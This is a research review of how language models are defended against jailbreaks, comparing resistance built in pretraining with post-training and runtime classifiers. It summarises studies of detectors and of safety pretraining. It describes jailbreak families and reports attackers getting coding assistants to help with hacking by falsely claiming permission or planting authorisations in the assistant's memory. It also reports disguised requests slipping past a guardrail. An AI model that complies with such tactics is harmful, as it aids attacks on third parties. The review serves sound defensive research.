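# Fixed pretraining data and changing jailbreaks: where to build a language model's resistance to attack

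## What is fixed early and what can be changed later

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, then train them further to act as assistants, which includes refusing some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model gives help its safety training should make it refuse. People keep finding new jailbreaks after a model's release, when most of its training text is already months old. Developers can build resistance to these attacks into the first and longest stage of training, into the shorter stages that follow, or into separate filters that run beside the finished model. How quickly they can change a defence depends heavily on where they put it.

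### The layers and what each costs to change

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The developer assembles a very large fixed collection of text, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) well from the tokens before it. The data freeze is the date after which nothing new enters the collection. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining, or a short stage just after it, that uses a smaller chosen set of documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, first with example answers and then with rewards. In the reward stage, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The runtime classifier comes last. It is a separate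 model or probe that reads requests or answers during use and can block them without changing the main model's weights.

Developers seldom publish what each stage costs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for an open model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. From the start of training to the final evaluation, the work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days, including only a day and a half for mid-training, and post-training took about nine. If the whole cluster is charged for throughout, the base model cost roughly $2.3 million, including about $75,000 for mid-training, and post-training cost about $440,000. These figures exclude the research used to develop the training recipe.

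The order of the stages also affects the cost of a change. Post-training builds on a particular base model, so a developer who changes the pretraining data has to pay for post-training again too. Changes late in training are much cheaper. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reward-training run for another 21 days on 224 processors, without changing the base model, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. At the same hourly price, the extra training would cost about $226,000. Olmo 3 is small by current standards, and the cost gap between the stages will be narrower at laboratories that spend heavily on reward training, but changing the pretraining data is probably still more expensive for them.

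Only the developer, or someone with a comparable computing cluster and collection of text, can redo pretraining, but anyone with the weights and the hardware can do further post-training. For an open-weight model, that includes people who want to remove the refusals and people who weaken them by accident through benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics).

The operator of a service controls its runtime classifiers and can change them in days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document reporting the developer's tests of its models, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights. Fable 5, the general-use product, has extra classifiers for fields including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of them fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners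 with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026 and by 11 June had changed how one of the new safeguards behaved. This shows that an operator can adjust a safeguard by changing a small part of the system, but not how long it takes to retrain a classifier, because the change concerned what happens after the classifier fires.

### Cutoffs and release dates in 2026

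NVIDIA publishes the clearest figures because it dates each training stage separately. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model released on 4 June 2026, the pretraining data ends in September 2025 and the post-training data in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The newest pretraining data was therefore at least eight months old at release, and the newest post-training data was a few weeks old. The gaps are nearly the same for the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, which was released on 11 March 2026 with pretraining data ending in June 2025 and post-training data ending in February 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

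Other developers give a single cutoff date, and their gaps look shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, puts the knowledge cutoff in June 2026, two to three months earlier. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives a cutoff of 30 April for GPT-6 Astra, which was released four months later, on 3 September.

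A knowledge cutoff gives the date of the newest material a model can draw on, but not the training stage that supplied it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. We would expect this pattern if later training had added newer documents to an older base. *LLMLagBench* (2025), an outside benchmark that looks for the dates at which a model's knowledge falls off, found similar layering in Claude Sonnet 4, with boundaries in February 2023 and December 2024. The developer states a cutoff of January 2025. A recent cutoff on a system card is therefore weak evidence that most of the pretraining text is recent.

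### A hypothetical timeline

In a hypothetical schedule, a developer freezes its pretraining data in month 0, releases the model in month 8 and retires it in month 20. The mid-training documents date from month 5 or earlier, and the post-training examples from month 7 or earlier. Nobody retrains the model after release, but the operator refreshes a runtime classifier every week. The table shows how far each layer's data can lag behind the newest attack.

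| Layer | Newest data | Age at release | Age at retirement | Average age in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | month 0 | 8 months | 20 months | 14 months |
| Mid-training | month 5 | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Post-training | month 7 | 1 month | 13 months | 7 months |
| Runtime classifier | renewed weekly | up to 1 week | up to 1 week | half a week |

When the model is retired, its pretraining data are almost 90 times as old as the classifier's data can be. A second round of post-training would close part of that gap. If it used fresh examples up to month 13 and were installed in month 14, the greatest age of the post-training data would fall from 13 months to seven. The classifier's one-week limit is a best case that holds only if somebody has noticed the new attack and added examples of it to the training set. The weekly refresh doesn't help against an attack that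 nobody has noticed.

The service life in the example is realistic. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's specification page for the model, lists a training-data cutoff of January 2026, a release on 9 June 2026 and a retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. The training data will therefore be more than 16 months old by the earliest retirement date, regardless of the interruption in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew the model and later redeployed it.

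### Kinds of jailbreak and how to count them

Role-play attacks give the model a character or a fictional scene in which its usual rules supposedly do not apply. Persuasion attacks offer reasons to comply, such as a claimed profession or a research purpose. Encoding attacks put the request into a form that safety training covered thinly, such as a cipher, program code or a less common language. Splitting attacks break a harmful request into parts that each look innocent, and multi-turn attacks work towards the goal over a long conversation. Prefilling attacks supply the first words of the model's answer so that it continues as if it had agreed. Optimised suffix attacks add a string found by automatic search, for which GCG is the standard method. Developers also train attacker models that write attempts, read the replies and try again.

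A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most harmful requests in a field, while a narrower one works for only one question. An unseen attack is of a kind that was not in the data used to build a defence. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes methods until one works, which is a much harder test than any fixed list of old prompts.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain harmful help, though studies differ in what they count as harmful help and as an attempt. Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this in its multi-turn tests, which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all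 n attempts allowed.

A detector should be judged on both its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. Either rate is easy to lower on its own, since a detector that flags everything misses no attacks. If a service gets ten million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a false negative rate of 4% lets 40 attacks through. A false positive rate of 1% flags about 100,000 harmless requests, and even 0.1% flags about 10,000, or ten for every attack.

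### Attack form and harm content

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, write a malicious prompt *x* as *e* ∥ *p*, an exploit joined to a payload. The exploit *e* is the attack form, the wording that fools the model. The payload *p* is the harm content, the harmful instruction itself. A universal jailbreak is an attack form into which the attacker can insert almost any harm content.

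The form of a jailbreak changes much faster than the harmful content it is used to obtain. New forms are easy to invent, spread when they work, and lose their value once developers train against them. The steps for making a known nerve agent stay the same whatever story surrounds the question. A defence can respond to either part. Training on a collection of role-play prompts may teach it what role-play prompts look like, whereas training it to recognise instructions for a chemical weapon teaches it about information that existed before the pretraining data was fixed.

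A pretraining dataset frozen in month 0 contains no examples of an attack form invented in month 15, but it does contain plenty of chemistry and a great deal of human writing about why people should not poison each other. If a model's resistance rests on that material, the age of the data does little damage.

But the staleness argument still holds when form is separated from content, because new forms of attack often work by hiding the content. A model that would recognise a request in plain words may miss it once an attacker has encoded it or spread it over thirty messages. Even a model that recognises the content may not refuse, since a prefilling attack can leave the content unhidden and interfere only with the step from recognition to refusal.

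What counts as harmful also changes a little, mostly because developers revise their rules. Piet and colleagues leave this out of their formal model, which holds the correct label for each prompt constant and lets only the mix of prompts shift. That is a sensible simplification for ten months of data. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for a new category, help with building frontier AI models, and three months later it decided to let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Rules that change like this are awkward to place in a layer that takes weeks and millions of dollars to redo.

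### Two positions

People who want safety to start earlier argue that post-training is shallow. They say it mostly changes which of the base model's tendencies appear, especially in the first words of an answer, and leaves the harmful knowledge and the readiness to continue any text in place. Prefilling attacks are consistent with this, since they skip those first words, and so is the ease with which benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. A tendency the model learned over trillions of tokens should be harder to remove than one added in nine days at the end. It would also be part of the weights, which matters for models like Nemotron because anyone who downloads them can leave out the classifier.

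The opposing camp holds that no fixed defence lasts, so effort should go into defences that can be updated quickly. Attackers can probe a released model for as long as it stays in service, and once one attack succeeds, the method can spread. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, whereas an operator can update a separate classifier far more often. They also found that a detector left unchanged misses more attacks as time passes. Anthropic already works partly this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists real-time classifiers, a bug bounty and rapid-response options for jailbreaks among the protections against weapons misuse. The drawback is that classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch,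 but still expects to block some benign uses.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers, and half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. Refusal rates were high, and the model also improved on its predecessors against adaptive multi-turn attackers quite unlike those used in training. Resistance trained into the weights can therefore carry over to unseen attacks, which counts against the view that fixed defences only memorise. The results give limited support to the case for pretraining, though, because OpenAI credits robustness training for the gain. Its alignment work also extended to the composition of the pretraining data, but the card does not separate what each stage contributed. The held-out attackers were also OpenAI's own and available before release, so the tests do not show how the model would withstand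 a year of attacks by outsiders.

The disagreement is easiest to see in month 19 of the timeline, when somebody publishes an attack form that did not exist at the data freeze. The first camp expects that, until classifiers are updated to catch the new attack, a model whose resistance began in pretraining will refuse more often than one that learned to refuse only at the end of training. The second camp expects that advantage to be small, or to disappear once attackers adapt, so that nearly all the protection comes from the defences the operator installed most recently. Testing this requires attacks newer than the defence and a record of when each one appeared.

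## A jailbreak detector left unchanged for nine months

Piet and colleagues built a dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, using jailbreaks that people shared online. It holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data, left it unchanged, and measured how many attacks it missed over the next nine months.

### Where the attacks came from

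About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The Internet Archive had kept 188 snapshots of the vote counts. After removing multi-turn attacks and incomplete entries, the researchers had 76 distinct exploits. They had no record of how often people used each one, so they simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day of the period. Each draw was equally likely to favour exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known, or exploits whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. An exploit could be drawn only from the day its vote count peaked onwards.

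The remaining 900 come mainly from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Its labels were too unreliable to use, so the team searched 2,674 prompts by keyword, read most of them, and kept about a third. Many of the rejected prompts were long role-play stories that worked for only one purpose. Most of the jailbreaks from both sources lacked a harmful question, so the team added a different one to each, chosen at random from a common pool. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a public chatbot. To clean it, the researchers generated an answer to every request, read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation filter had flagged, and found 54 hidden jailbreaks.

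Three quarters of the attacks are therefore simulated draws from 76 texts, with about 40 draws per text. Vote totals change slowly, so the novice rule adds some gradual change to the data. The peak-day rule adds abrupt change, because it makes each exploit appear suddenly at the height of its popularity. The dataset is good evidence that jailbreaks changed during 2023, but weaker evidence of how fast they changed.

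### What the detector missed

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests. The detector missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Even a small miss rate matters because attackers can reuse and share the attacks that get through.

The exact size of the rise is uncertain because it comes from a single training run and the dataset has only roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 20 missed prompts. But the researchers repeated their main comparison ten times, and the unchanged detector did clearly worse over the whole period than one they retrained every week.

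The detector gives each prompt a score, and the operator chooses the score above which prompts are blocked. Both the false positive rate and the miss rate depend on that choice. Weekly retraining cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and from 2.0% to 0.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. These four miss rates are averages over the test period, whereas the 5.5% is for the last month alone, at the 0.1% setting. The table also includes PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, and active monitoring, a separate method described below.

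| Method | False positive rate | Attacks missed | Missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 1% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Trained once, on the first month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 420 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30 |
| Active monitoring, attacks that drew a harmful answer | 1% | 4.1% | 410 |
| Active monitoring, all attempts | 1% | 18.5% | 1,850 |
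| PromptGuard | 1% | 13.1% | 1,310 |

All of these detectors might do worse in real use. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple attack classifiers on 18 datasets and then tested them on datasets left out of training. On one model, the AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912. Across four models the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points, partly because the classifiers had learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. JailbreaksOverTime could have the same problem, since nearly all its attacks come from two sources and its harmless requests from a third. A detector that relied on the style of JailbreakChat prompts would look very accurate. It might also seem to lose accuracy more slowly than it should, because that style could persist after any particular exploit had disappeared.

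### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Weekly retraining needs human labels only for the first month. The researchers first train the detector on that month's data. At the end of each week after that, they add every prompt that arrived to the training set, treating the detector's verdicts as correct labels. They then retrain on everything collected so far and use the new detector for the following week.

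A detector can learn from its own labels when a new jailbreak shares enough with older ones for the detector to label it correctly. Retraining then teaches it the parts of the prompt that were new, so it can also recognise a later jailbreak that keeps only those parts. In the main experiment, the detector's own labels were almost identical to the true ones, and retraining on them worked as well as retraining on human labels for every prompt.

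A sudden change in attacks breaks self-labelling, because if the detector takes an unfamiliar attack for a harmless request, the next round of training teaches it that such prompts are harmless. Piet and colleagues did not test a sudden change in their retraining experiments, but starting with one week of labelled data instead of a month had a similar effect. The self-labelled detector then missed 2.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. It missed 4.4% if they retrained monthly and 4.5% if they retrained every two months, no better than a detector they never retrained. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-labelling was worse than leaving the detector alone. The detector's own labels were at fault, since with human labels the miss rate stayed at 0.4% or below in all these conditions.

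The method was also fragile in other ways. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data, to save money, raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. A smaller model, TinyLlama, had a miss rate of 5.4% with its own labels and 0.3% with human labels.

Evidence from a working product suggests that sudden gaps are common. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. On a type of threat it had not been trained for, nearly all the guardrail's mistakes tended to be of one kind, either missed harmful requests or false alarms. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, and it wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play. Retraining on those verdicts would have meant labelling more than half of the gambling requests as safe in the training data.

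Sangfor uses a more guarded process. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, software agents write and check about 4,000 training samples, and the company retrains the guardrail. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of the 15 threat scenarios the company needed to add. Ming and colleagues kept the human check partly because it makes the process harder to poison with false examples.

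Fifteen scenarios in about two months seems much faster than the gradual change of 2023, but the two measures differ. Sangfor counted gaps in its guardrail, and some of those gaps were old. Role-play is one of the oldest jailbreaks, and gambling was a new category of harmful content rather than a new form of attack. The inputs a detector receives can change suddenly even when no one has invented a new attack.

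### Testing what a suspected jailbreak unlocks

Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring to detect attacks unlike any in the training data. It tests whether the exploit in a prompt is universal, rather than judging the prompt by its wording.

The monitor starts with prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation filter has flagged as harmful. A language model separates each prompt into the exploit and the harmful question, which it does correctly about 95% of the time. The monitor then puts ten known harmful questions into the exploit, one at a time, and sends the results to a small test model. Each question concerns a different type of harm, and the researchers had checked that the test model refuses all ten without the exploit. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. It requires several types because a model sometimes answers the original question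 instead of the substituted one. All ten answers would then show the same type of harm, and the monitor would not report a jailbreak.

The monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this figure as the share it caught. The monitor missed 18.5% of all attempts, mostly because it never examines attacks that the model resisted. Its accuracy did not decline over the ten months.

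The monitor's advantage appeared on two automatic attack methods that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, the monitor caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the detector retrained weekly caught 14% and 10%. Testing an exploit's effect clearly carries over to unseen attacks better than recognising its text, although the monitor still missed about half of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It also can't start until the model has given a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for analysts than to blocking them on first use.

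A later method looks for new sources of attacks without waiting for harm. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a stream of attack prompts with every known source, using the model's internal representation of each prompt. The system raises an alarm only when, for three checks in a row, no single known source explains the last ten prompts well. It detected 46% of unseen sources, and a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 65%. Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that were flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points. The test assumes a run of attack prompts from the same source, but a real service would first have to pick those prompts out of ordinary traffic.

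### From a detector to a model's own training

Piet and colleagues hold the protected model fixed and change only the detector, so their study does not test whether a model's refusals weaken as fast as the detector does. Attacks that the detector misses can also still fail. The test model gave no harmful answer to 43% of the attacks that the weekly retrained detector missed.

The researchers drew nearly all the harmful questions at random from one pool, so the mix of harm content was about the same in December as in February, but the attack forms changed. A detector that relied on the harmful question alone should have got little worse, except where a newer form hid the question better. The rise in misses therefore suggests that the detector had learned to recognise forms, as we would expect after a month of training on them.

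Refusals that a model learned from known jailbreak prompts could plausibly become less effective in the same way. This is less plausible for refusals that depend on recognising the harm, but it remains open whether models should be taught to recognise harm during pretraining.

The unchanged detector was fine-tuned only on data from the first month, but Meta released its base model in 2024, after every attack in the dataset. Some of those attacks had been public for more than a year by then, so the model's pretraining text may have included them. A detector built entirely in early 2023 might have declined faster.

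The threat model is also narrow, covering only single-turn attacks written by people who do not know the detector exists. An adaptive attacker could raise the miss rate much faster. The researchers left optimised attacks such as GCG, which was already public in 2023, out of the main dataset because they were less common, cost more to run and required more expertise.

### What attackers type

More recent evidence comes from attackers' own prompt logs. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses logs from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported on 4 August 2026 that hackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

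Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found that most of the time the attackers just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Many attackers said they owned the target, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Others split the work across sessions and files, or wrote a standing authorisation into the assistant's memory so they would not have to repeat the claim.

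The models did refuse some requests. One declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Another objected repeatedly to an operator's attack tool, but only after building the basic version. A third operator switched to an uncensored model because the original kept refusing.

Talos gives no success rates, and the sample over-represents people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. The logs also come from coding and hacking, where a claim of permission is often true. A security tester may really own the server, but hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to want instructions for a nerve agent, so we can learn little from the logs about how people try to get help with weapons.

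*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), a much larger study of more than two million conversations, also found little sign of escalation. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation, and the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level over time. The assistants' answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. But they identified jailbreaks by toxic language, which would miss a politely worded request for malware, and their time trend comes from WildChat alone. Jailbreaks can also change form without becoming more complex. A detector trained on one role-play script may miss a new script of the same length and difficulty.

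The kinds of attack in use probably change more slowly than the kinds in papers, because researchers get credit for new methods, while attackers only need one that works. The pace therefore also depends on the defenders. Piet and colleagues attribute the changes of 2023 partly to developers training their models against known jailbreaks, which forced users to find others. If simply claiming to have permission works in 2026, few attackers have reason to learn GCG. Published methods can still reach real traffic, and Ming and colleagues found that requests rewritten in classical Chinese or disguised as mathematics got past Sangfor's guardrail.

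The Talos logs also show a weakness that newer training data would not fix. A false claim to own a server can match an honest one word for word, so a detector that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish them. An attacker can also evade the detector by splitting a task across sessions so that no single prompt contains the attack. Defending against these methods requires tracking the work across sessions, checking the claim by some other means, or refusing help that is too dangerous to give even if the claim is true.

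## Refusal dialogues in the pretraining data

A developer who wants a model to recognise harm before post-training can change its pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite harmful web pages as lessons and turn the worst pages into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and another declines. They then trained a small model, SafeLM, on the altered data. They report that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, though about half of that drop depends on a change in how the model generates its answers.

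### Four treatments for harmful text

The team first scored web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. Pages with nothing unsafe score 0, those with stereotypes or moderate violence score 3, those with slurs, conspiracy theories or detailed references to crime score 4, and those with threats or instructions for harmful acts score 5. A language model and a smaller text classifier both scored each page, and the team used the higher score. This caught more of the unsafe pages but also flagged more harmless ones. One scorer that the team tried but did not adopt gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

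Pages with scores from 1 to 3 go to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which rewrites them for schoolchildren. The result may be a textbook chapter, a podcast script or a conversation between a parent and a child. The model has instructions to keep every idea, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read on its own. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

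The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues, which form a dataset called RefuseWeb. For example, a page promoting an investment fraud might become a conversation in which one person asks for help writing the sales pitch. The other acknowledges the request without judging the person, declines, explains the harm and may suggest an alternative. The team also replaced the speaker labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations, so that the refusals would not all have the same chat format. A second dataset, Moral Education, retells the dialogues as articles like those on educational websites, which explain the ethical point in the third person, without dialogue.

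In the fourth treatment, the team inserted a special token, called a tag, at random places in harmful text, with the insertions amounting to 5% of the text's length. Harmless text never contains the tag. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag at some point in an answer roughly estimates how harmful the text has become.

SafeBeam uses that estimate during decoding, the step that turns a model's predictions into text. It is a variant of beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers going at once. Each round works as follows:

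1. Extend every partial answer *y* with several likely next tokens *t*, which gives a set of candidates *y* + *t*.
2. Score each candidate by its log-probability: log P(*y* + *t*) = log P(*y*) + log P(*t* | *y*).
3. Compute P(tag | *y* + *t*), the probability that the tag would come next, and discard the half of the candidates for which it is highest.
4. Keep the *k* most probable of the remaining candidates and repeat.

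The third step has no threshold, so SafeBeam discards half the candidates even when all are harmless, and keeps the milder half when all are harmful. SafeBeam also depends on both deployment and pretraining. An operator can switch it on or adjust it without retraining anything, but the model learns which text to tag mostly in pretraining, from data that may not cover newer attacks. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave SafeBeam out.

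SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights and the same design as SmolLM2, an open small model. It was trained for 600 billion tokens, according to its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*. For comparison, the team trained a standard model on the raw pages. Both models then received nearly the same post-training on ordinary conversations and two public safety datasets, so the standard model also learned to refuse.

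### What the 8.4% includes

In these tests, another model judges whether each answer complies with the harmful request. The requests given to post-trained models come from four public benchmarks. Base models do not reliably answer requests, so the team gives them the openings of harmful texts to continue.

| Tested after | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
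|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Further training on school mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The headline figures come from the bottom row, where the paper's chart has 8.3% and its abstract 8.4%. They measure how well refusals survive benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Immediately after post-training, all the models refused nearly every request, so a company that serves a model itself and never fine-tunes it further would see little benefit on this test.

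The mathematics training also made the safety-pretrained model much easier to attack. Maini and colleagues call the increase in attack success marginal, but under ordinary decoding the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. The altered text accounts for 15.8 points of the 30.5-point gap between the standard model and the best result, and the tags and SafeBeam together account for the other 14.7. An attacker who can choose the decoding method can therefore use ordinary decoding and get the model to comply with almost a quarter of harmful requests.

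The team also added the text treatments one at a time and repeated the mathematics test. Training only on pages with a score of 0 gave a worse rate than training on the raw pages, 43.8% against 38.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1%, and the moral-education articles to 23.0%. The team credits moral education with the largest gain and gives a final figure of 20.0% in the text, but the chart shows 23.0%. With either figure, the articles lowered the rate less than the rewriting or the dialogues did. The articles were also added last, when the training data already contained the same lessons as conversations, so they might have contributed more without the dialogues.

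The evidence for putting the tag into pretraining is less clear. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with the tag in pretraining, and about 30% of the time against a model that had standard pretraining and was given the tag only in post-training. From the description in *Safety Pretraining*, the second model also seems to have lacked the rewritten pages and dialogues, in which case the gap cannot be attributed to the tag alone.

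The altered text did not noticeably reduce general ability. Average scores on nine standard benchmarks were 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with all the text treatments. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one, although SafeLM refused some ordinary requests in the later tests in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). But both models are weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the model trained with SafeLM's recipe scored 28.8%. A model at that level has little dangerous knowledge to reveal and little ability to decode a disguised request.

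### What the dialogues can teach about later attacks

The instructions to the model that generates RefuseWeb list types of harm, including hacking, physical harm, fraud, disinformation and violations of privacy, and then describe a good refusal. They do not call for jailbreaks such as role-play, ciphers, claimed credentials or long build-ups, so a known jailbreak could get in only if a harmful page happened to contain one.

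Attack forms are added later, in post-training, where WildJailbreak is one of the two safety datasets. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes it as a set of adversarial examples for research on jailbreak robustness. The standard model was also trained on WildJailbreak, so SafeLM's advantage probably doesn't come from training on more attack forms. This supports the case for pretraining, since known attack forms go out of date fastest.

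The harm content and the habit of refusing remain. The rewritten pages and the tags mainly teach the harm content, by attaching a warning to a subject in any kind of text where it appears. The dialogues also teach the habit of refusing, because a harmful request in them always leads to a refusal. Since the speakers have many different names and jobs, the model has some reason to learn refusal as a general pattern in conversation rather than a response to one chat template.

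A new role-play story that leaves the harmful request in plain words should therefore be the easiest unseen attack for such a model to resist. Encoded requests should be harder, because they hide the content that the model has learned to recognise. The dialogues may help even less against prefilling. In the format that the instructions describe, the refusal comes at the start of the reply, so the model gets no examples of somebody who begins to help, notices the problem and stops. The format also has only a single request and answer, which prepares the model poorly for multi-turn attacks.

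Maini and colleagues' tests cannot confirm or refute these predictions. All four benchmarks were public before SafeLM was trained, so none of them contains attacks newer than the data. The results also do not separate the effect of learning about harms from the effect of learning to refuse, because each dialogue teaches both. Researchers could separate the two by removing one type of harm, such as fraud, from the dialogues while leaving it in the rewritten pages. If the model still refused to help with fraud as often as before, it would have learned a general habit of refusing that it could apply to other harms it knew about.

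How much the method can be expected to help also depends on the type of harm. The scoring scale puts abusive language and conspiracy theories in the same band as detailed references to crime, and web text contains far more abuse than weapons chemistry. In the follow-up study on timing, the researchers acknowledge that their broad notion of safety would probably need more work to cover biological weapons and cybersecurity. Developers most need protection against universal jailbreaks in those two fields.

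### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

SafeLM's pretraining includes safety data from the first token. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether the data are needed that early. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. Until then, each model trained only on pages the scorers rated safe. A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained only on safe pages throughout and never received the interventions.

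Each pretraining run used 32 processors for six or seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate used for Olmo 3, each run would cost about $10,000. Four runs of Olmo 3's base training would cost more than $9 million, which helps explain why the timing experiment has been done only on a very small model.

The best time to start depended on the test and the decoding method. Ordinary decoding here means drawing each token at random from the ten most likely.

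| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix attack (GCG) | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, and may pick up shallow rules of thumb if the safety data arrive too early. SafeBeam depends instead on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which the model has longer to learn if the tags are there from the start. When a simple classifier used the models' internal activations to separate safe from unsafe web text, it did best on models that had seen the tags from the start, which fits the explanation for SafeBeam. The separation was still modest, with a middle-layer AUC of roughly 0.66 to 0.71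 across all the models, where 0.5 is chance.

The GCG test is the only one in either study that applies a jailbreak method to the requests. The researchers searched for a new suffix against each finished model, so the suffixes could not have been in the training data, although the method dates from 2023. Under ordinary decoding, changing when the interventions started made no noticeable difference. One of the four models never received them, so the result also suggests that the safety data did little against a suffix search.

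SafeBeam did much better against the suffixes in the models that started at 20% or 60%. But the search for suffixes only tried to make the model begin with agreement and took no account of SafeBeam, so the result measures how SafeBeam copes with an attacker who does not know about it. An adaptive attacker with the weights could look for suffixes that also keep the tag's probability low.

The models also differ in how much safety data they saw. The model that started the interventions at 0% of pretraining had them for all 600 billion tokens, the one that started at 20% had them for the last 480 billion, and the one that started at 60% had them for the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues admit this, but point out that the models with more safety data were not consistently safer, and conclude that timing has an effect apart from quantity.

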